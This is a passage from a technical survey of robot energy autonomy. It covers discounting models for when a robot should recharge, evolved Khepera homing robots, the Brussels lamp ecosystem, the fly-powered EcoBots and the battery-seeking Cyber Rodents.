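Wawerla and Vaughan contrast their robot, whose owner does not care how long it lasts, with earlier robots built by Birk, which learned to value survival. The owner's indifference is built into their model, which leaves out the price of the robot. It is much less convincing as a claim about real owners.

When the robot has just enough charge to get home, running flat gains the owner at most 42.5 seconds of work, however steep the discounting. If the owner would rather give up that much work at that moment than lose the robot, the robot should turn back. Almost any owner of an office robot would make that choice. A rescue team might not, if those seconds could save someone's life, but its reason for running flat would be that the work is worth more than the robot, rather than impatience.

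Adding the robot's price to the objective amounts to penalizing a flat battery by the cost of replacing the robot rather than the effort of rescuing it.

The discount factor cannot replace that price. Wawerla gives three reasons for discounting: it makes the robot work promptly, reflects the owner's need to recover an investment, and allows for the robot eventually breaking. The last two call for very mild discounting. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, an hour's delay lowers the value of work by less than a thousandth of one per cent. If β is the robot's chance of surviving each second, a β of 0.9979 would mean that it breaks down after eight minutes on average.

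Exponential discounting handles urgency badly over longer periods. Someone trapped in a mine today needs help within minutes, and so will someone trapped tomorrow. At a β of 0.9979, tomorrow's rescue is worth practically nothing today, so in the model the robot will run flat for a slightly better result on the present job. An owner who expected another emergency would also want to count the value of having a working robot when this one ends.

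In most real settings, a robot that runs flat can be recovered. A US patent, *Autonomous machine for docking with a docking station and method for docking*, describes how the user has to find the robot, perhaps somewhere hard to reach, carry it to an outlet and wait a few hours while it charges. The possibility of rescue makes running flat less bad than it is in the model, and can even make it worthwhile. With β at 0.9997 and no penalty for the rescuer's effort, the office robot should work until it is flat if someone will have it back on the charger within about four minutes; otherwise it should drive back itself.

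The model also assumes that the robot knows exactly how much energy it will use. The drive home needs 170 ampere-seconds, and a 6-second delay, which was within the simulator's normal variation, needs another 12. Keeping those 12 in reserve postpones three seconds of work. At a β of 0.9997, a robot that stalls on the way home loses future work worth about 730 seconds, so the extra reserve is worth keeping if the robot would otherwise stall on more than about one trip in 250.

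A real robot needs a larger margin, because its battery gauge may be wrong and its work may take more power on some days than on others. *The Autonomous Recharging Problem*, a paper on teams of robots, lists working out how a task affects battery life as one of the remaining technical challenges. Wawerla and Vaughan suggest using average rates where the true ones vary. Averages are good enough for choosing how long to charge, since a small error there has almost no effect. They are a poor guide to when to turn back, because a robot that keeps only enough energy for an average trip home will stall whenever the trip takes more.

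## The evolved Khepera robots: recharging that nobody rewarded

Wawerla and Vaughan calculated when a robot rewarded only for its task should return to its charger. Twelve years earlier, a small robot in Lausanne had developed similar behaviour without anyone calculating it. Its controller came from artificial evolution, in which a program repeatedly copies the highest-scoring controllers and makes random changes to the copies. In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada (1996) wanted to test whether a complex behaviour could evolve without a term for it in the fitness function, the scoring formula.

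### The robot, the arena and the score

The Khepera robot has two wheels, measures 55 millimetres across and weighs 70 grams. Floreano and Mondada put it in a walled arena of 40 by 45 centimetres in a dark room. A tower of small lamps stood in one corner, and a black patch on the floor below it, with a radius of about 8 centimetres, represented a charger. The simulated battery started full, lost the same amount of charge at every control step and lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds. It refilled instantly when the robot crossed the patch. A life ended when the battery ran flat or after 150 steps, whichever came first.

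Eight infrared sensors detected nearby walls, two light sensors responded to the lamps, and a sensor under the body distinguished the black floor from the grey. A twelfth input gave the battery's charge level. The inputs fed a neural network with five intermediate ("hidden") units and two outputs, which set the wheel speeds. The hidden units also received their own activity from the previous step, which gave the network a short memory.

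A set of 102 numbers defined each network and stayed fixed throughout a life. Each generation had 100 sets, which the one physical robot tried out in turn. The program started with random numbers, gave the higher-scoring sets more copies in the next generation, swapped sections between some of the copies and slightly altered some of the numbers. The run lasted 240 generations and took ten days.

At each step the robot earned

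Φ = V(1 − i)

where V is the average speed of the two wheels and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The assigned task was therefore to turn the wheels fast and keep away from walls. The program added up Φ over the robot's life, leaving out any step on the black patch, and divided the total by 150 however long the robot had lived. It did not discount later steps.

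### Why returning pays

No term in this formula refers to energy, but a robot with a flat battery can't earn any more fitness. Floreano and Mondada estimated that the highest fitness a robot could reach in practice was about 0.7. As a rough illustration, suppose a robot earns 0.7 for every step off the patch and each visit to the patch takes three steps.

| What the robot does | Steps alive | Steps that earn fitness | Fitness |
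|---|---|---|---|
| Never crosses the patch | 50 | 50 | 0.23 |
| Crosses it once by chance, after 30 steps | 83 | 80 | 0.37 |
| Returns whenever five steps of charge are left | 150 | 141 | 0.66 |
| Reaches it after 30 steps and stays there | 150 | 30 | 0.14 |

In the early generations, a robot that crossed the patch by chance could score well above one that moved just as fast but missed it. It therefore left more copies of itself, and any change that made a crossing more likely gave its descendants a further advantage. Chance crossings were plausible because the arena was small and the patch covered nearly 3 per cent of its floor.

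A robot that stays on the patch lives as long as possible but scores less than one that lets its battery run flat. The designers chose to leave time steps on the patch out of the score, so the fitness function did take account of the charger, but only as a place where the robot earned no score. This made little practical difference. Floreano and Mondada later observed that Φ was almost always close to zero on the patch anyway, because the nearby walls left the robot so little room to move. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, say the nearby walls are why the evolved robots stayed only long enough to turn round and leave.

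Floreano and Mondada suggested repeating the experiment without a fitness function and copying the robots that lived longest. In the illustration, the robot that parks on the charger would then tie for the best score, so selection would no longer favor leaving the charger.

They had already evolved Kheperas to drive round a corridor, using a similar formula with an extra factor for driving straight. In a later overview, *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, they say the two experiments show that different environments can produce very different behaviour under nearly the same fitness formula. The comparison is loose, because the second robot also had more sensors, a larger network and a battery. Of these, the battery matters most for recharging. Every life in the corridor lasted 80 steps whatever the robot did, so a charger would have been useless.

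### How close to empty the robots ran

The best robot of the last generation left the patch quickly and came back only when its charge was about 10 per cent, enough for five more steps, or just under two seconds. Floreano's follow-up paper on the same robots, *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, puts the charge on arrival at about 2 per cent, enough for one step.

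Returning late improved a robot's score, since every visit used up steps that earned nothing and the approach to the corner earned little because of the walls. But the gain from waiting until the battery was almost empty was small. In the illustration above, a robot that recharges after every 25 steps still scores 0.63. The robots could safely return with so little charge left mainly because the battery drained at exactly the same rate in every life and its gauge was always right.

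Once the robot had found the patch, it returned to it reliably, by varying routes. It failed only when it started from rest in a few combinations of position and direction. It then used up its whole battery without reaching the patch, usually missing it by a few millimetres and at worst by 3 centimetres. It could reach the patch from the same places if it was already moving, because its short-term memory then held different activity.

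Floreano and Mondada got comparable results from other random starting networks in only 150 generations. But the robots never learned to reach the patch regularly when the arena had small obstacles from the beginning. Adding the obstacles only after the robots had learned to recharge worked a little better, but after almost 1,000 hours the best robots could still reach the patch from only a very few starting positions. They thought this raised a serious question about how well the method would work in harsher environments.

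### What the network responded to

To test whether battery charge controlled the robot's route, Floreano and Mondada started it from four places equally far from the patch. It avoided the patch each time when its battery was full, but drove straight there from all four places when it had six steps of charge left.

They also switched off the lamps. The robot crossed the arena and turned at the walls much as before, then spent its last 18 steps driving in circles, apparently looking for the light. From this they concluded that it normally began steering toward the charger with about a third of its charge left, before its last turn at a wall.

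Recordings from the five hidden units fitted this account. During a run, one unit's activity stayed low, apart from brief changes after turns, until the battery reached a critical level. It then rose steadily until the robot arrived at the patch. The researchers also held the network's feedback at its average level, placed the robot at regularly spaced points and recorded a single response at each. In this test, the same unit's activity varied with location. It was similar at neighbouring points, and the pattern across the points changed when the robot faced the other way. The pattern was much the same whether the battery was full or low, although the unit's activity had reflected charge while the robot was moving.

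Floreano and Keller compare this to the "place cells" of the rat hippocampus, which are active when the animal is in a particular spot. The likeness is only in what the cells do, since the robot spread information about location across most of its five hidden units. *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents* describes a similar result in evolved simulated foragers, in which one neuron switched the whole network from one mode of behaviour to another.

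A robot can return to its charger regularly without any of this. Seth (1998), in *Noise and the pursuit of complexity*, evolved the homing behaviour again in simulation, with different amounts of random noise in the sensors and movements. Robots evolved with little noise drove straight and turned when they met a wall, which happened to take them across the charging patch at intervals. They carried on as before when Seth removed the light, and their hidden units responded almost entirely to the walls and hardly at all to the light or the battery. Robots evolved with a lot of noise scored no better, but they circled in the dark and searched for a missing patch, as the real Khepera did. Only the robots evolved with noise worked when Seth transferred their networks to real Kheperas.

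Regular recharging is therefore weak evidence that a robot responds to its battery level. Floreano and Mondada have much stronger evidence because the robot's route changed when they changed the battery's charge.

### Who worked out that charge was useful

Floreano calls finding the charger and returning in time "sub-goals" that serve the final goal in the fitness function. Two of his tests suggest that this describes the evolutionary process better than it describes the individual robot. In the first, he stopped the patch from recharging the battery. The robot arrived with its battery nearly empty and explored the patch until the battery ran out, although steps there added nothing to its fitness. In the second, he moved the lamps to another corner and left the patch in place. The robot went to the lamps and searched around them until its battery ran out.

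A robot that treated charge only as a means to more driving would have had no reason to stay on a dead charger. This robot lost little by staying, since it had only a few steps of charge left, and the charger had always worked during its evolution. Still, it seems to have had a fixed response to a low battery, which was to go to the light and look for black floor. Charge had only instrumental value under the fitness function, but the individual robot never had to infer that, because generations of selection had built the resulting behavior into its network.

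An individual robot couldn't revise that response either, because its network did not change during its life. When Floreano moved the lamps and let evolution continue, robots that performed as well as the old ones appeared within about 20 generations. That is less than a tenth of the original run, but it still required about 2,000 more robot lives.

### What the simulated battery left out

Running flat did almost no harm in this experiment. A cable powered the real robot throughout, so an empty simulated battery only ended the current controller's scoring, and the next controller began with a full one. The run used 24,000 lives. Wawerla objects to trial and error because a mistake with a nearly empty battery ends a robot's learning, but that objection did not apply here.

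Khepera's real battery lasted about 40 minutes and took another 30 to charge. Floreano and Mondada estimated that the same run would have taken about six years with that battery. Their simulated battery made the experiment possible, but it also simplified the problem. The charging patch refilled it instantly, so the robots never had to decide how long to charge. A full life lasted 57 seconds, enough for two or three useful visits to the charger, which was always in the same corner.

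The experiment shows that a task reward alone can produce timely recharging in a physical robot, with real sensors and friction. None of these robots ever had to give up a long stretch of work to charge, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would.

### Slower charging and a charger the robot could not sense

In *Evolving Symbolic Controllers*, Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag (2003) made a simulated Khepera give up reward while it recharged. The robot earned fitness only by driving forwards outside the charging area. Its battery lasted 285 steps, and a full charge took 100. The robot had no floor sensor to detect the charger, which was in a different place in each trial, so it had to rely on a light that marked the area and on its battery reading. Godzik and colleagues counted only forward movement because, in an earlier task, half of the runs with one type of controller had scored highly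 by jerking back and forth at full speed, which was possible because the simulator did not model inertia.

They compared four designs over at least ten runs each. A "classical controller" set the wheel speeds directly, while a "symbolic controller" chose between going forward, turning left and turning right. The other two were supervisors, which chose at each step from four behaviours that had already evolved separately: avoiding obstacles, following light, stopping and sweeping the area. One supervisor's behaviours set the wheel speeds, and the other's used the symbolic commands.

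| Design | Average best score | Loss in an arena three times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic supervisor | 6,442 | about 12.5% |
| Classical controller | 6,044 | a few per cent |
| Symbolic controller | 5,902 | about 10% |
| Classical supervisor | 5,845 | more than 20% |

A supervisor that did nothing but avoid obstacles until its battery ran flat scored about 3,200. A score above 6,400 meant the robot could keep going indefinitely, and the symbolic supervisor was the only design to average that much. It explored until its charge was dangerously low. When it saw the light, it spun quickly, drove there and stayed until its battery was over 90 per cent full. It almost never used the light-following behaviour, apparently because the obstacle-avoiding behaviour got it to the light faster.

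Most of the robots without a supervisor used a cruder method. They stayed close to the charging area and wandered in and out of it, picking up a little charge each time. They scored only slightly less. This makes sense because the score rewarded driving, including the drive to the charger, and a hundred steps of charging allowed the same amount of driving whether the robot took them all at once or a few at a time. The office robot got no reward while travelling, so short visits would have lowered its total much more.

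The two methods failed in different conditions. In the larger arena, the symbolic supervisors explored too far and turned back too late, while the robots that hovered near the charger were hardly affected. About 100 more generations of evolution restored the classical controllers' scores, but the supervisors recovered only half of their loss. Supervisors that evolved in the large arena from the start scored above 6,400 again, so the design could cope with the distance. The earlier ones had evolved to turn back at a certain charge in the smaller arena, and that habit was as unreliable elsewhere as a fixed threshold that an engineer had set for a different building.

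Halving the charging speed had the opposite effect. The symbolic supervisors stayed on the charger longer, because they left when the battery was nearly full rather than after a set time. The classical controllers never stopped to charge, and none survived beyond one trial.

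## Robots that had to earn their energy: the Brussels ecosystem and the EcoBots

The evolved Kheperas could refill their simulated batteries whenever they crossed the black patch, and nothing they did elsewhere in the arena affected the supply. In the 1990s, researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel built an arena where the robots had to work to keep power flowing to their charger. Constructor University's web page on the project, *Robot Ecosystem*, credits the basic idea to Luc Steels and to David McFarland, who also studied the work–refuel cycle. Andreas Birk was one of the researchers who experimented with it.

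### Lamps that drained the charger

The arena contained a charging station with a bright white light on top, small mobile robots made partly of LEGO, and several boxes with lamps inside. The lamps and the charging station shared one energy supply, so each lit lamp left less for the robots, and when all the lamps were at full strength there was not enough for recharging. A robot could dim a lamp by knocking against its box, but the lamp would grow bright again. Steels called the lamps "parasites" in a text for the 1995 catalogue of Ars Electronica, an Austrian arts festival.

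Constructor University describes the lamps as a working task "paid in energy". Toda's Fungus Eater had to choose between getting fuel and doing its job, but the Brussels arena was wired so that the robots' job, dimming lamps, also supplied their energy. A designer would otherwise use a reward function to make that link. A robot still had to divide its time between the lamps and the charger, but it could not stay well charged if it neglected the lamps.

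The robots started fighting the lamps without needing a reward. Each robot ran several simple behaviours in parallel, and its controller added up their effects on the motors. One steered the robot towards the lamps' flickering light, and another made it back away from anything it touched. A robot therefore drove at a lamp's box, bumped into it, retreated and repeated this until the lamp was too dim to attract it. Nobody programmed the number of knocks, but a stronger lamp received more of them.

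Rewarding robots with energy becomes more complicated when several share a charger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot uses 4 units of energy to dim a lamp, which leaves an extra 12 units for the charging station before the lamp recovers. A robot that collects all 12 has a net gain of 8. If four robots share the charger equally, each gets 3, so the one that dimmed the lamp loses 1 and the other three gain 3 each. Any of the four would do better to leave the lamps to the others. But if none of them dims a lamp, they gain nothing, whereas if each dims one, they all have a net gain of 8.

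The ecosystem is a prisoner's dilemma with several players, and Constructor University says that researchers can model it that way to study how cooperation evolves or how robots learn to cooperate. Steels designed the experiment so that no robot could survive alone, although the robots also competed for the charger. A later version added a "head", a camera that could see well but could not move, so it could not reach the charger and had to cooperate.

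### Learning to survive

A robot with the right built-in behaviours will attack the lamps without learning that this keeps it alive. In *Discovering the competitors*, Steels (1996) used a model of the arena in which the robot had to discover that attacking the lamps kept it alive. The experiment tested whether one way of representing control processes could capture the important variations in behaviour. If so, a program could generate variations and select among them by trial.

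According to Wawerla and Vaughan, the robots in Birk's *Learning to Survive*, also from 1996, learned to choose between recharging and fighting off the competitors, and the value they maximised was "survivability". Wawerla and Vaughan do not say how much longer the robots survived because of what they learned.

Survival is a sensible thing to maximise in this arena, because to last a long time a robot has to attack lamps while it has energy to spare and charge when it does not. If it attacks a lamp with a nearly empty battery, it may run flat before it gets back to the charger. If it docks when all the lamps are bright, it will get very little energy. The designer does not need to decide how much charging is worth relative to work, unlike the owner of the can-collecting robot, who had to decide how many cans a rescue was worth.

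The experimenters still set the exchange rate when they chose how much power each lamp would draw. If Birk's robots moved to an office with an ordinary mains charger, the same value would lead them to plug in and stay there. That policy scored 0.14 in the Khepera illustration and would be useless to an owner who wanted work done.

Even in the Brussels ecosystem, the robots had to do only a limited amount of work to survive. Once they could keep their batteries full, dimming another lamp gained them nothing, so an owner who wanted the whole arena dark would have found some lamps still lit. The office robot had no such limit, because each extra second of work earned it more reward.

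### SlugBot and the first fuel cells

The Brussels researchers invented a job that supplied their robots with energy. A group in Bristol tried to find food for robots in the natural world. Its first attempt, SlugBot, was meant to catch slugs and use them as fuel. Gardeners and farmers want to get rid of slugs anyway, so SlugBot's job would also have supplied its energy.

Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2006), in *Energetically autonomous robots*, describe the plan for a group of robots to carry slugs to a shared digester, where microbes would turn them into methane. A fuel cell would convert the methane to electricity, and the robots would return to draw on the stored energy. Alternatively, the robots could carry their own fuel cells and collect methane. Either way, they would have to stay within reach of the digester. A robot that digested its own food could go wherever there was food,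 but it would have to carry the extra weight.

According to The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot*, the 2000 prototype could find and pick up slugs, but its combustor and methane fuel cell were never going to produce enough energy for it to run on its own. No choice of reward could have fixed this, because if foraging uses more energy than it brings in, the battery will go flat no matter when the controller decides to forage.

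The group then turned to microbial fuel cells, which generate electricity without methane. In one chamber, bacteria break down food and release electrons to an electrode. The electrons flow through the robot's circuits to a second electrode, while hydrogen ions cross a membrane between the two sides. In EcoBot-I, the first robot in the series, the bacteria ate sugar and the second electrode used ferricyanide, a chemical that ran out. According to The Engineer, the robot eventually poisoned itself with its by-products.

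EcoBot-II used oxygen from the air instead of ferricyanide, and a mixture of bacteria from sewage sludge instead of a single species. It carried eight cells around a foam body 27 centimetres across and weighed 780 grams. Melhuish and colleagues put one dead housefly in each cell. Burning a fly in a calorimeter released about 88 joules, so the eight flies contained about 700 joules.

### A burst every few minutes

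Each cell produced about 20 microwatts on average, or 160 for all eight. The totals that Melhuish and colleagues give imply that a burst of activity used about 0.06 joules, enough to lift the robot about 8 millimetres. A burst lasted two or three seconds, so it needed roughly 150 times as much power as the cells could supply. The robot could not move continuously at a lower speed, because 160 microwatts was too little to turn its motors.

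The cells therefore charged a bank of capacitors, which store electricity and can release it quickly. When the stored energy reached an upper threshold, a circuit connected the capacitors to the motors, two light sensors, a temperature sensor and a radio. The robot moved a few centimetres towards a lamp, measured the temperature and transmitted the reading. When the energy fell to a lower threshold, the circuit disconnected them all, and the robot stood idle until the capacitors had recharged. Melhuish and colleagues call this "pulsed behaviour".

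In *Artificial symbiosis*, by Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, the robot ran on flies, moved about every 14 minutes and took some six hours to travel 50 centimetres. Melhuish and colleagues tested other foods over the same distance, and the robot took nearly eight hours on rotten peach and more than 15 on sugar. With flies and the old ferricyanide electrodes, it needed only about two hours, but in bench tests those electrodes deteriorated after the first week while the air electrodes improved.

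In the long runs, the robot kept going for 11 days on average and 12 at most, and covered about 2 metres, with a maximum of 2.15. Melhuish and colleagues say it repeated its cycle about every 14 minutes throughout, but this does not fit their count of 150 moves in 264 hours, which is one every hour and three quarters. The bursts used 9.5 joules in total, or 1.35 per cent of the energy in the flies.

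The two thresholds correspond to the office robot's charging time and charging threshold, but the lower one is easier to set. EcoBot-II carries its power source, so it needs no reserve for returning to a charger, and its bacteria keep producing electricity while it stands still. When it reaches the lower threshold, it only has to wait, so it can safely use all the energy above that threshold in every burst.

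The upper threshold depends on what the owner wants. Raising it would give longer moves and longer gaps between temperature readings. An owner who cared only about temperature could leave out the motors and get readings more often. Ieropoulos and colleagues say that EcoBot-II was slower than EcoBot-I because it had to divide its energy among three tasks instead of using it all for movement. The designers set this division by connecting all three tasks to the same trigger, rather than leaving it to a reward.

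It was probably not the best setting even for those tasks. Ieropoulos and colleagues had found that sludge cells deliver a stronger burst after a longer rest, because they accumulate sulphide while disconnected. They estimated that changing the timing of charge and discharge could improve the robot's performance up to tenfold, but they did not try it on EcoBot-II.

A fixed trigger also cannot save energy for something more important. Melhuish and colleagues describe two sensors, one that reports at regular intervals and another that waits for some event and reports it immediately. EcoBot-II's circuit would work well for the first. The second should keep its charge once the capacitors are full, but EcoBot-II's circuit would use it at once, and the sensor might have none left when the event came.

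They see doing nothing as an important option for such robots because it makes larger tasks possible later. To choose when to do nothing, a robot must estimate what the energy will be worth, and making that estimate also takes energy, as it did for Toda's Fungus Eater. A robot with 160 microwatts may do better with a simple electrical trigger than with a controller that plans more cleverly but uses up energy that could have powered several bursts of activity.

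### A robot that only fed itself

People still did much of the upkeep for EcoBot-II. They fed it flies and moistened its air electrodes with artificial seawater, and the robot had no way to get rid of its waste. EcoBot-III, which the group completed in late 2010, did more for itself. The Engineer describes two ways of feeding it. Pheromones and ultraviolet light would attract flies, or the robot could take in liquid food such as partly treated sewage. Enzymes broke down the food in an artificial stomach, and a pump sent the resulting liquid to 48 fuel cells in two tiers. Overflow from the upper cells fed the lower ones and then recirculated. Once a day, another pump pushed the undigested remains into a litter tray.

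The Engineer gives each cell's maximum sustainable output as 50 watts, almost certainly a misprint for 50 microwatts. The 48 cells together would then produce at most 2.4 milliwatts, about 15 times the average output of EcoBot-II's cells.

The group tested the robot in a temperature-controlled enclosure, where it moved along a steel track between a liquid food supply and a water supply. It ran for seven days, until a mechanical pump broke. Because the test used liquid food, it did not show that the robot could live by catching flies. For the next model, Ieropoulos planned to put maggots in the enclosure, let them turn into flies, and check whether the robot ran longer than its initial energy could account for, since any extra energy would have to come from the flies.

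During its week in the enclosure, EcoBot-III gathered food only to get the energy to gather more. It succeeded as a demonstration, because the aim was to close the loop between feeding and movement, but by McFarland and Bösser's standard it was worthless to an owner. EcoBot-II used only 0.06 joules in each burst of activity, but with each burst it transmitted a temperature reading that might be useful to someone.

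### Energy balance as the whole objective

A research group at the University of Tsukuba in Japan proposes judging an outdoor robot's success entirely by energy. The robot measures the current flowing into and out of its battery during each action and learns to prefer actions with a better energy balance. The group considers this a "universal" evaluation function that a robot could use to learn to survive in any environment. The proposal includes no experimental results, but its consequences for a working robot can be worked out arithmetically.

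The energy balance of an action is the charge after it minus the charge before it. When these balances are added up over a day, the intermediate levels cancel, so the total is the final charge minus the initial one. Suppose the office robot, which has a 2.8 ampere-hour battery, starts empty. If it charges fully and never leaves the charger, its total is 2.8. If it charges, works until it has just enough energy to return, and charges fully again, its total is also 2.8, even after a hundred such cycles. The score is the same whether or not the robot works.

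The same cancellation makes potential-based shaping harmless when added to a task reward, but here there is no task reward. If a designer discounts later energy balances, the robot that stays on the charger even earns more reward, because the robot that leaves loses charge first and regains it only later.

Energy balance is more useful to a robot that has no charger and must find its own energy outdoors. Such a robot can at least learn from it which actions yield more energy than they use, although none of SlugBot's actions did. Energy balance also suits work that produces fuel. Ieropoulos and colleagues suggest that a robot could monitor a city's sewers and get its energy by clearing blockages. The owner would then not need to specify a separate reward for clearing them.

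However, the robot would depend for its energy on the slugs that its owner wants to get rid of. In a walled garden where slugs breed, a SlugBot with a working fuel system could eat them all in the first month, but it would then run out of energy. If it always left enough slugs to restock the garden, it could eat for years. The more it valued future energy, the more reason it would have to keep some slugs alive, so a patient robot would end up farming them. A robot that discounted future energy steeply would clear the garden, as the owner wants, and then run flat.

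The gardener could avoid this by rewarding the robot for a garden without slugs and providing an ordinary charger for when the food runs out. Charge would then again matter only as a means of keeping the garden free of slugs. The robot would no longer be self-sufficient in the way the Bristol group intended, but a gardener has little reason to care.

Designers more often keep a task reward and subtract a penalty for the energy used. The size of the penalty sets an exchange rate between energy and work, which the Brussels arena had set implicitly through its wiring. Because the office robot draws 4 amperes while working, a penalty of more than a quarter of a unit of reward per ampere-second would make every second of work a loss, so the robot should never leave the charger. A smaller penalty may not help either, since this robot has only one way of working and can't switch to one that uses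 less energy.

The energy penalty can help a robot that has several ways of doing the same job, such as a walking robot with a choice of gaits. Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (2025) point out in *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* that even then, the designer has to tune the penalty's weight carefully or saving energy will harm the task. They propose a training method that has no such weight and aims to reduce energy use without harming task performance. The robot then saves energy by choosing among good ways to do the job, and it gains nothing by leaving the job undone.

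## The Cyber Rodents: reward for capturing batteries

The Cyber Rodents are small wheeled robots that receive a reward whenever they capture a battery pack. Kenji Doya, a neuroscientist, and Eiji Uchibe ran the project in Japan in the 2000s, at the ATR research institute in Kyoto and the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST). Capturing batteries was one of the robots' two main rewards, and the other was also unrelated to work. The can-collecting robot, by contrast, had a task reward, and a charging bonus was only a hypothetical addition to it.

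The project set out to explain where rewards come from. Doya starts with human emotions. Hunger, thirst and pain help an individual survive, while love and sexual desire help it reproduce. He suggests that even the desire for fame or money can somehow be traced back to survival and reproduction. His group therefore built robots that had to find their own energy and copy their own programs, to learn what mechanisms this requires. *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (Elfwing, 2007), a doctoral thesis on much of the evolutionary work, calls these two constraints self-preservation and self-reproduction.

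### A robot that can feed and mate

A Cyber Rodent is 22 centimetres long, weighs 1.75 kilograms and drives on two wheels at up to 1.3 metres per second. It has a wide-angle camera, a chip that picks out patches of colour in the image, and infrared sensors that detect obstacles. The battery packs stand on the floor with coloured lights on top. To recharge, the robot drives up to a pack and latches on to it with a magnetic jaw. OIST's *Look Who’s Evolving Now*, an article for general readers, describes the charging contacts as "electrode teeth".

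Two robots can exchange "genes", lists of numbers that set parts of their programs, through an infrared port, which the researchers call mating. This replaces the central program that picked and copied the best Khepera controllers. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018) uses the term "embodied evolution" for methods like this, in which the robots themselves select and exchange genes during their activities.

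The group had only four Cyber Rodents, far too few for a population, so Elfwing stored a set of virtual agents in each robot and let them take turns controlling it. When a virtual agent "died", the robot stayed where it was and another agent took over.

### What earned a reward

Elfwing and Doya (2014), in *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, give a reward of +1 for capturing an energy source, +1 for a successful mating and 0 for everything else. They subtract nothing for the energy a robot uses or for running out of it. However, a robot that runs out of energy dies, so it loses any reward it might have earned later.

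A robot earns 1 for capturing a battery pack whether its own battery is full or about to run out of charge. The capture is therefore rewarded for its own sake. The can-collecting robot had to drain its battery before it could collect another bonus, but a Cyber Rodent that only maximised this reward could go straight from one pack to the next.

In the 2014 study, a second layer of the program could interrupt this. At each step, it decided whether the robot should look for energy or a mate, using weights that evolved over generations. The robot did not compare the two rewards in this choice, so giving both a reward of 1 did not make a battery pack and a mating equally important.

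### How a robot learns to reach a battery

At first, according to Doya's early account, a Cyber Rodent wanders because its program sends random commands to the wheels. As it associates rewards with what it sensed and did beforehand, it gradually learns to drive straight to the nearest pack. Later experiments used a learning method called Sarsa, which estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action a in each state s. For foraging, the state is the angle and distance to the nearest pack. After each step, the program makes the correction

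Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where r is the reward and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves each time. The part in square brackets is the error, or how much better things turned out than the estimate.

Suppose η is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and all the estimates start at zero. The robot is one step from a pack, drives forward and captures it. If we ignore anything that happens after the capture, the error is 1, so the estimate for driving forward from that position rises from 0 to 0.1.

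On its next attempt, the robot starts two steps away and drives forward. It earns nothing on this step, but its next action has an estimated value of 0.1. The error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the estimate for driving forward from two steps away rises to 0.009. The robot then captures the pack, and the estimate for the last step rises from 0.1 to 0.19. After many repetitions, the last step is worth 1, the one before it 0.9 and the one before that 0.81.

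One extra step on the way to a battery pack reduces the pack's value to the robot by a tenth, so the robot learns to drive straight to it. Driving straight also saves energy, although the reward doesn't depend on energy use.

The camera can measure so many angles and distances that the robot would take too long to learn about each one separately. Elfwing used tile coding, which divides them into overlapping regions, so that a correction at one position also changes the estimates for similar positions. He also used evolution to adjust additional rewards for getting closer to a pack or facing another robot. These were potential-based shaping rewards, which leave the best policy unchanged.

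Shaping rewards give the robot feedback long before it reaches the battery pack. Another way to speed up learning is to pass part of each error back to earlier steps immediately, and a setting called λ controls the share. In Elfwing's simulations, agents that mated more often had evolved smaller values of λ. He took frequent mating as a sign of good shaping rewards and concluded that such rewards reduce the need to pass errors back.

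Learning to mate was harder, because the partner moved and was learning too. Elfwing first concluded that each robot had to repeat an action for several steps to make its movements predictable. He later called that conclusion premature, because the robots learned without this rule once he switched to Sarsa and finer tile coding.

*Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence* (Doya and Taniguchi, 2019) shows four examples of evolved reward functions for capturing batteries and four for mating. The accompanying figures range from 35 to 40 time steps per battery and from 56 to 130 per mating. The choice of shaping reward made little difference to battery capture because a stationary pack was easy to find, but a poor choice could more than double the time needed to mate.

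### The lazy robot

MIT Technology Review's *I, Rodent* (2004) describes a visit to the colony. Two robots were circling each other, others were looking for batteries, and one just sat there. Doya called it lazy, saying, "It doesn't expend energy to get a reward." The article adds that the robot probably would not last long.

Under the reward in the 2014 paper, a robot has no reason to skip a battery pack to save effort, because a capture earns 1 and driving carries no penalty. Discounting makes a distant pack worth less, but still more than the zero that the robot earns by sitting still. If the lazy robot had the same reward, it was not earning more by saving effort, though Doya's remark makes it sound as if the robot had decided that a pack was not worth the effort.

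More likely, it had not learned to forage. Until a robot captures its first battery pack, it earns zero whether it drives or sits still, so the fixed rewards do not encourage it to move. Random exploration is then its only way to learn that packs earn a reward. Elfwing's agents soon evolved to do almost no random exploration, which works if shaping rewards guide the robot from the start but can leave it stuck otherwise. Elfwing and Doya report that even late in evolution, a few simulated agents never captured a battery or mated, usually because they got trapped in a corner and did not learn how to get out. The magazine does not explain the lazy robot's behaviour, which a hardware fault could also have caused.

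According to the magazine, the robots were rewarded for approaching a battery, but in Doya's account and the later papers they were rewarded for capturing it. The magazine may have been describing shaping, which rewards approach.

When a real robot has a full battery and nothing to do, its owner would prefer it to stay put, because driving to another battery pack only uses energy. The Cyber Rodents' reward encourages the robot to capture another pack anyway. In the 2014 simulation, sitting still saved no energy, because agents lost the same amount at every step whether or not they moved.

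A later simulation lets evolution set the penalty for effort. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), Kanagawa and Doya do not fix in advance how rewarding it is to eat or to move. Each agent inherits a reward function from its parent with random changes, learns to maximise that reward during its lifetime, and eventually dies of hunger or old age.

### Keeping the battery reward above a floor

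Adding rewards together lets a robot make up for too little of one with more of another. Uchibe and Doya tried a different approach, in which the robot maximises one reward while keeping the long-run average of each of the others above a floor. In symbols, it maximises the average of r₁ subject to

average of rᵢ ≥ Gᵢ

for every other reward rᵢ, where the designer chooses the floor Gᵢ.

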